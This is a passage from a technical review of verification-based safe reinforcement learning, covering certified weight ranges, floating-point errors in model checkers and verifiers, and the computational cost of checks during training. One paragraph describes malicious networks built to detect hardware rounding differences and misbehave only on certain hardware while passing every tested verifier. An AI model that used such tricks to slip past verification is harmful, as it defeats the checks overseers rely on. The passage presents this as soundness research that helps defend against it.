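| Ordinary | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Ordinary training made only about one in eight critical decisions unsafe, but nine of the ten agents evidently faced one of those decisions on their usual route. In a second task, where the agent collects apples and has to avoid poisoned ones, ordinary training and EWC each left unsafe choices in 7% of the critical states, yet every test run was safe, presumably because the agents never visited those states.

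SafeAdapt computes a range for each weight, and any policy whose weights all stay within their ranges is safe. It computes these ranges with the same interval arithmetic that verifiers apply to inputs. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. For example, if a weight of 0.5 may vary by 0.1 and training raises it to 0.75, SafeAdapt sets it to 0.6. Training can then continue indefinitely without another check.

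To certify the ranges, the method must show that the policy's most probable action is safe in every critical state. Suppose three of four actions are safe and their probabilities add up to more than 3/4. At least one of them must then have a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action is below 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. The total probability of the safe actions changes smoothly with the weights, which makes it suitable for optimisation.

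The guarantee covers the holes on the old map but not those on the new one. It applies only when the agent takes its most probable action, so it doesn't cover random exploration. The designer also has to label the unsafe actions in a finite list of states, and each of those states needs at least one safe action, which a car already going too fast to stop doesn't have.

Here too, a check can pass trivially. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), who developed the underlying technique in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, note that an update that changes nothing is always safe, so they search for the largest certified region they can find. But Anisimov and colleagues warn that even a large region may contain no policy that reaches the goal. On an 8 × 8 lake, their agents did somewhat worse on the new map than agents trained without the restriction. When tasks come in sequence, the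 weights must stay where all the certified regions overlap, and each new region can only shrink that overlap.

Other methods limit how far the new policy's *behaviour* can move from the old one's. Anisimov and colleagues object that the resulting safety guarantees weaken as episodes get longer. Suppose the old policy fails in at most 1% of episodes, and the new policy can make any action at most 1.05 times as likely as it was under the old one. Over 10 steps, the upper limit on the new policy's failure rate is 1.6%. Over 100 steps it is 131%, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

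### When the arithmetic is wrong

A verifier can return the wrong verdict even when the model and specification are correct, because it computes with rounded numbers. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives a small decision process in which the probability of an event is slightly above one half. When PRISM checked whether the probability was at most one half, it returned "true" with its default settings and "false" with exact fractions.

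Besides rounding, the algorithm's stopping rule can cause errors. The most common algorithm, value iteration, improves its estimates step by step and usually stops when they hardly change. Suppose an agent has a 0.0001 chance of failing at each step and otherwise tries again forever. It will eventually fail with probability 1. But the first estimate of that probability is 0.0001, so if the algorithm stops when the change is below 0.001, it stops there and reports a 0.0001 risk of failure.

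*Interval iteration* avoids this by computing a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when they are close together. The program also has to round the lower bound down and the upper bound up. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents a version that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and is now built into the model checker mcsta. The steps that prepare the model for this calculation still need their own proofs.

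The neural network that runs on a robot also differs slightly from the one in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that verifiers bound the output of an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds after each operation and may add numbers in a different order. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They built networks that detect such differences and behave badly only on certain hardware, and every verifier they tested missed the bad behavior.

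Those networks were built to be malicious, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. A small margin in the specification should cover most rounding error, but it can't cover this kind of attack, because the attacker can make the change in behaviour as large as they like.

A more thorough answer is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools for this and finds that they don't yet scale to large networks. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

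### Which methods achieve which aim

The table compares the methods by the three aims of safe reinforcement learning, assuming that the model is right and the verifier is sound.

| Method | Final policy verified | Every intermediate policy verified | Every action safe while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, penalties or constraints from counterexamples | if the last check passes | no | no |
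| Training on boxes or reachable sets | if the last check passes | no | no |
| Learning a certificate with the policy | if the search finds one | no | no |
| Shield computed in advance | only with the shield on | only with the shield on | yes |
| Anderson and colleagues' REVEL | yes | yes | yes |
| SafeAdapt | yes, on the old task | yes, on the old task | no |
| Rewarding a language model for passed checks | no, only the outputs checked | no | only if each output passes before use |

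The first row requires a real verifier at the end, so Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's method, which uses only a falsifier, achieves none of the three aims.

The "yes" for shields applies only if the specification is absolute and the shield also screens exploratory actions, so it does not apply to Brorholt and colleagues' shield. REVEL achieves all three aims only because the designer supplies a safe policy and a worst-case model before learning begins.

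## What verification costs during training and after it

Nearly every guarantee in that table requires at least one verifier call, and most loops make many. A call can take less than a second or more than an hour, so its running time often determines when and how often a developer can check a policy.

### Measured costs

| Study | Measurement | Cost | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | model checking, per round | 1.39 s at 64 states, 22.9 s at 4,096 | four-core PC |
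| Ji and Filieri | finding one counterexample, average per task | 0.08 to 3.87 s, with 6 to 21 counterexamples per offline phase | laptop |
| Gross and colleagues | building and checking one induced chain | 0.25 s at 14 states, 4,223 s at 1.8 million | laptop |
| Jin and colleagues | checking, average per iteration | 1.2 s (pendulum) to 3,266 s (cart-pole) | 32-core workstation |
| König and colleagues | one check, median per task | 23 s (MountainCar), 180 s (CartPole); out of memory in 40 of 48 CartPole runs | high-end GPUs |
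| Tan | verifier calls in one training run | about 199,662 | eight data-centre GPUs |

The machines, tasks and verifiers all differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. They are more useful for working out what makes each method slow.

In Zhou and Li's grid world, a check took 1.39 s at 64 states and 1.43 s at 256, so most of that time probably went on starting the model checker. Checks took longer on larger grids, but the learner's computing time grew faster. Finding the best policy for a reward and computing its feature expectations took 0.04 s on the smallest grid and 32.4 s on the largest, so the check's share of each round fell from 96% to 40%. A full round at 4,096 states took 57 s, so a search that ran to its 50-round limit would take about 47 minutes.

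In Ji and Filieri's experiments, the time taken to find a counterexample depends more on the size of the abstract model than on the size of the environment. DiscreteGrid has 3,200 states, but its abstract model has 30, and the optimiser took 0.08 s per counterexample. FrozenLake has 64 states, of which 50 remain after merging, and the optimiser took 0.71 s. MarsRover's abstract model has 149 states, and the optimiser took 3.87 s. The 21 counterexamples in each of MarsRover's offline phases therefore take about 81 s in total, unless the optimiser searches for several in parallel.

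Gross and colleagues' tool, COOL-MC, spends most of its time building the chain that it checks. On the 10 × 10 collision-avoidance grid, building the chain took 3,106 s because the tool has to query the policy network in each of a million states, and checking it took 226 s. For a model of the Atari game James Bond, with about 160,000 states, building took 1,997 s and checking took 0.28 s. On a 12 × 12 collision grid, building took almost two hours, and then the check failed.

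Trainify needs only one network query per box, so larger networks hardly slow it down. When Jin and colleagues widened the hidden layers of a mountain-car network from 16 to 200 neurons, Trainify's checking time rose from 26.8 s to 29.1 s. Verisig 2.0's rose from 45.5 s to 3,709 s on conventionally trained networks of the same two sizes. Trainify's checking time depends on the number of boxes, and its three slowest checks were on tasks with four state variables. On cart-pole, training took 135 s and each check took 24 times as long. On the pendulum, training took 771 s and the check took 1.2 s. Trainify was slower than Verisig on one small network for the B1 system, where it needed 89 s for a property that Verisig verified in 4.6 s.

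Checks can also take more time and memory as a policy improves. König and colleagues' verifier stops at the first violation, so it finishes quickly on a bad CartPole policy. On a better one, it runs for more steps and has to store more boxes. This is probably why memory ran out more often in the loops that trained on counterexamples than in those that didn't. For another 13 training seeds, memory ran out during the first check, before the verifier had found any violation. König and colleagues excluded those seeds, so their figures understate how often verification runs out of memory.

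For language models, the number of verifier calls matters more than how long each one takes. Each batch in Tan's first Dafny run had up to 128 programs to check. If each call took 5 s, 199,662 calls would take more than 11 days one after another, but only a little over two hours with 128 running at once. Letting the model revise its answers adds more calls. Tan's later run used 16 tasks per batch, four episodes per task and up to four attempts per episode, for up to 256 calls per batch. Tan chose a model with only 7 billion parameters for the first run partly because sampling and checking so many programs takes a lot of computation.

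### Train a new policy or correct the old one?

When a trained policy fails its check, the developer can train new policies from scratch until one passes or put the failed one through a correction loop. Let

- T be the time for a full training run,
- V the time for a check,
- R the time for the shorter training in one correction round,
- p the chance that a newly trained policy passes, and
- k the number of correction rounds the loop needs.

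It takes 1/p attempts on average to get a new policy that passes. Counting from the beginning, the costs are:

```
new policies until one passes:   (T + V) / p
correction loop:                 T + V + k(R + V)
```

By the time the first policy has failed, the developer has already paid T + V for it. The failure doesn't bring the next success any closer, so new policies will still cost (T + V)/p on average. The loop is therefore the cheaper way to continue if

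k(R + V) < (T + V)/p

Suppose full training takes 60 minutes, each correction round includes 6 minutes of training, and the loop needs four rounds. The table lists the additional minutes needed after the first failure.

| Case | Check | Chance that a new policy passes | New policies | Four correction rounds | Loop is cheaper up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 10 | 20% | 350 | 64 | 21 rounds |
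| Slow check | 600 | 20% | 3,300 | 2,424 | 5 rounds |
| Quick check, most policies pass | 10 | 80% | 87.5 | 64 | 5 rounds |

With the quick check and a low pass rate, correction takes much less time than training new policies. With the slow check, the shorter training saves very little time, because a correction round takes almost as long as a new attempt. The total time then depends mainly on the number of checks, which is k for the loop and 1/p for new policies (here, four and five). When most new policies pass, it can make sense to discard a failed policy that looks hard to correct.

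König and colleagues' MountainCar experiment gives real values for most of these quantities. The original training took a million steps, and each correction round took 100,000. Across all 60 runs, the loop used 150 rounds and produced 53 proofs, so each proof took an average of 2.8 rounds, or about 283,000 training steps, plus roughly a minute of checking. Training a new policy would have taken a million steps even if it were certain to pass, so the loop saved training steps whatever the value of p. None of the six original policies passed, but six is too few to estimate p well. If p were 0.39, all six would still fail about one time in 20.

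The formula gives no answer for CartPole. Each correction round added only 0.2% to the original 50 million training steps, but neither the original policies nor the corrected ones had a proof for all 200 steps, so there is no success rate to put into either side of the formula.

The formula also treats V and p as constants. In practice, V may grow as the policy gets safer, and p is zero if no policy can pass because the verifier is too coarse or the network is too large. When p is zero, more training won't help, whether it starts from scratch or from the failed policy.

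### Calling the verifier less often

The simplest way to reduce verification work is to skip checks that are unlikely to be useful. Ji and Filieri look for counterexamples only when the agent's recent violation rate is probably above the limit. Their test adds almost no work because it uses episodes that the agent runs anyway, and it triggers fewer searches as the agent becomes safer. However, the test would almost certainly miss failures as rare as those of the CartPole tree with 12 failing starts, so a policy with a strict specification still needs a full check at the end.

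A quick test can also run before a slow one. Tan's system first compiles each program with verification switched off, so Dafny attempts a proof only for programs that compile. For neural networks, a falsifier can first search for failures until it finds no more. Ideally, the verifier then runs only once, to prove that none are left.

Boetius and colleagues tested running a falsifier before the verifier on the image classifier from their repair experiments. The falsifier started from ten random points and followed the network's gradient towards a violation. It was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Using it first was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs, and using only the verifier was fastest in 26%. The verifier often still found failures that the falsifier had missed, and the repair loop needed several more rounds.

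How much time a falsifier saves depends on the network. On the aircraft-control networks, this falsifier generally missed the failures. A different falsifier found them, again about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the repair as a whole sped up by less than that because some repairs needed more rounds and some of the final verifier calls took longer than they did without a falsifier. On the smallest networks, the verifier was already so quick that a falsifier saved no time.

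### Stopping at the first counterexample

If the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, the correction loop can run forever, as the example with θ showed, but finding the worst counterexample takes longer.

Boetius and colleagues ran the same verifier in two modes, one that searched for the worst counterexample and one that stopped at the first it found. On the image classifier and the aircraft networks, searching for the worst usually led to fewer rounds, but stopping at the first was faster overall in most cases because each search was much shorter. With a limit of three hours per repair, stopping at the first repaired all of the aircraft networks, while searching for the worst repaired 82.5% and ran out of time on the rest. The repaired networks from the two modes were about equally accurate. On two sets of smaller networks, the modes usually took about the same time.

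These checks look at a network's output for a single input. A verifier that follows a policy over many steps may behave differently, especially if one late violation is much easier to correct than another. Stopping early also doesn't shorten the last check, which must rule out every violation.

With probabilistic specifications, listing all the paths in a counterexample can be slow when the bound is high. Zhou and Li suggest using a lower bound for this step, so that the generator stops sooner and returns only the most probable failing paths. This gives the learner fewer failures to learn from, but it doesn't affect the proof, because the model checker still tests the policy against the original bound.

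### Reusing earlier proofs

Most verifiers start from scratch after a correction, even if it changes the network only slightly. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a verifier that records how it divided the problem for the old network. It reuses the most helpful divisions on the updated network, but it still has to prove each piece for the new weights, so the result remains sound. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a verifier that starts from scratch, and up to 43 times as fast.

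In the earlier example, a 2.4-fold speed-up would cut each later check from 600 minutes to 250, and four correction rounds would take 1,024 minutes instead of 2,424. This makes the loop more attractive than training new policies, which would not resemble the old one closely enough for the old proof to help. But a round of reinforcement learning may also change the weights a lot, which would probably make the speed-up smaller.

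*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way for a verifier to reuse its earlier conclusions, but only while the network stays the same. For any given input, each neuron of a common type is either active or inactive. If the verifier finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible throughout a region of inputs, it can skip that combination when it splits the region and checks the parts. When the researchers added this to the Marabou verifier, checks ran up to 1.9 times as fast. New weights could make the combination possible, so a correction loop would have to discard these conclusions after each round of training.

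### Smaller pieces and smaller models

Splitting the state space can make a hard check manageable. For MountainCar, König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 16,384 narrow ranges and verified each one separately. The car always starts at rest, so they had to split only its position. They did not split the starting region for CartPole, which has four variables, where the same number of pieces would give only about 11 ranges per variable.

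Jin and colleagues instead shrink the model after building it. They merge all boxes that differ only in variables the property doesn't mention. For the property that the car eventually reaches the hilltop, boxes with the same range of positions become one state, whatever their velocities. The smaller graph is a further over-approximation, so a proof for it is still valid. But a slow car and a fast car at the same position now share a state, so the graph may contain paths where the slow car moves on as if it were fast, or the reverse. The model checker has less to explore but may report more false alarms.

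### Early checks and late checks

A check during training tests a policy that is about to change, so a counterexample may only confirm that the agent hasn't finished learning. In the example with 60 minutes of training and a 10-minute check, ten checks during training would take 100 minutes, longer than the training itself.

Because COOL-MC doesn't steer the learner, the developer has to decide after each check whether to stop, continue or change the reward. COOL-MC also has to rebuild the chain for each check, since a changed policy may reach different states. Ten checks of the 10 × 10 collision grid would take more than nine hours on the laptop that Gross and colleagues used.

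The argument for checking early is that a fault found late may be hard to undo. Jin and colleagues add that adjusting a trained network can affect the property being checked unpredictably, so repeated training and checking may not make the network more reliable. The MountainCar results are more encouraging, since most of the loops ended with a proof after little extra training.

If the agent handles only a few situations badly, a short correction may be enough. If the reward favours an unsafe action, or the network is too large for the verifier, the developer has to change the design and train again. An early check can catch a design fault before training finishes. Suppose the developer checks the policy once, after 6 minutes of training, and the check takes 10 minutes. If there is a design fault, they find it after 16 minutes instead of 70, which saves 54 minutes. If there isn't, they lose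 10 minutes. The check saves time on average if the chance of a design fault is above 10/64, or about 16%. This assumes that the developer can tell a design fault from the ordinary mistakes of a policy early in training.

The developer can find some faults before any training. Zhou and Li note that computing the safest possible policy shows whether any policy can meet the specification. On the wet floor, this would rule out a bound of 0.05. Running the verifier on an untrained network of the intended size gives a rough estimate of how long later checks will take, though checking a safer policy may take longer.

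Some methods need verification during training. REVEL must verify each new symbolic policy before using it, and Trainify needs the verifier's output to refine its boxes. For other methods, if the agent trains in a simulator and only the final policy has to be safe, it takes less computation to use a falsifier during training and leave the full check until the reward has levelled off.

None of the experiments in the cost table tests that advice directly. König and colleagues' two loops ran their checks at the same points in training, and Jin and colleagues used a different verifier for each kind of training. A direct test would use one task, one verifier and a fixed amount of computing time, and vary only the timing of the checks.
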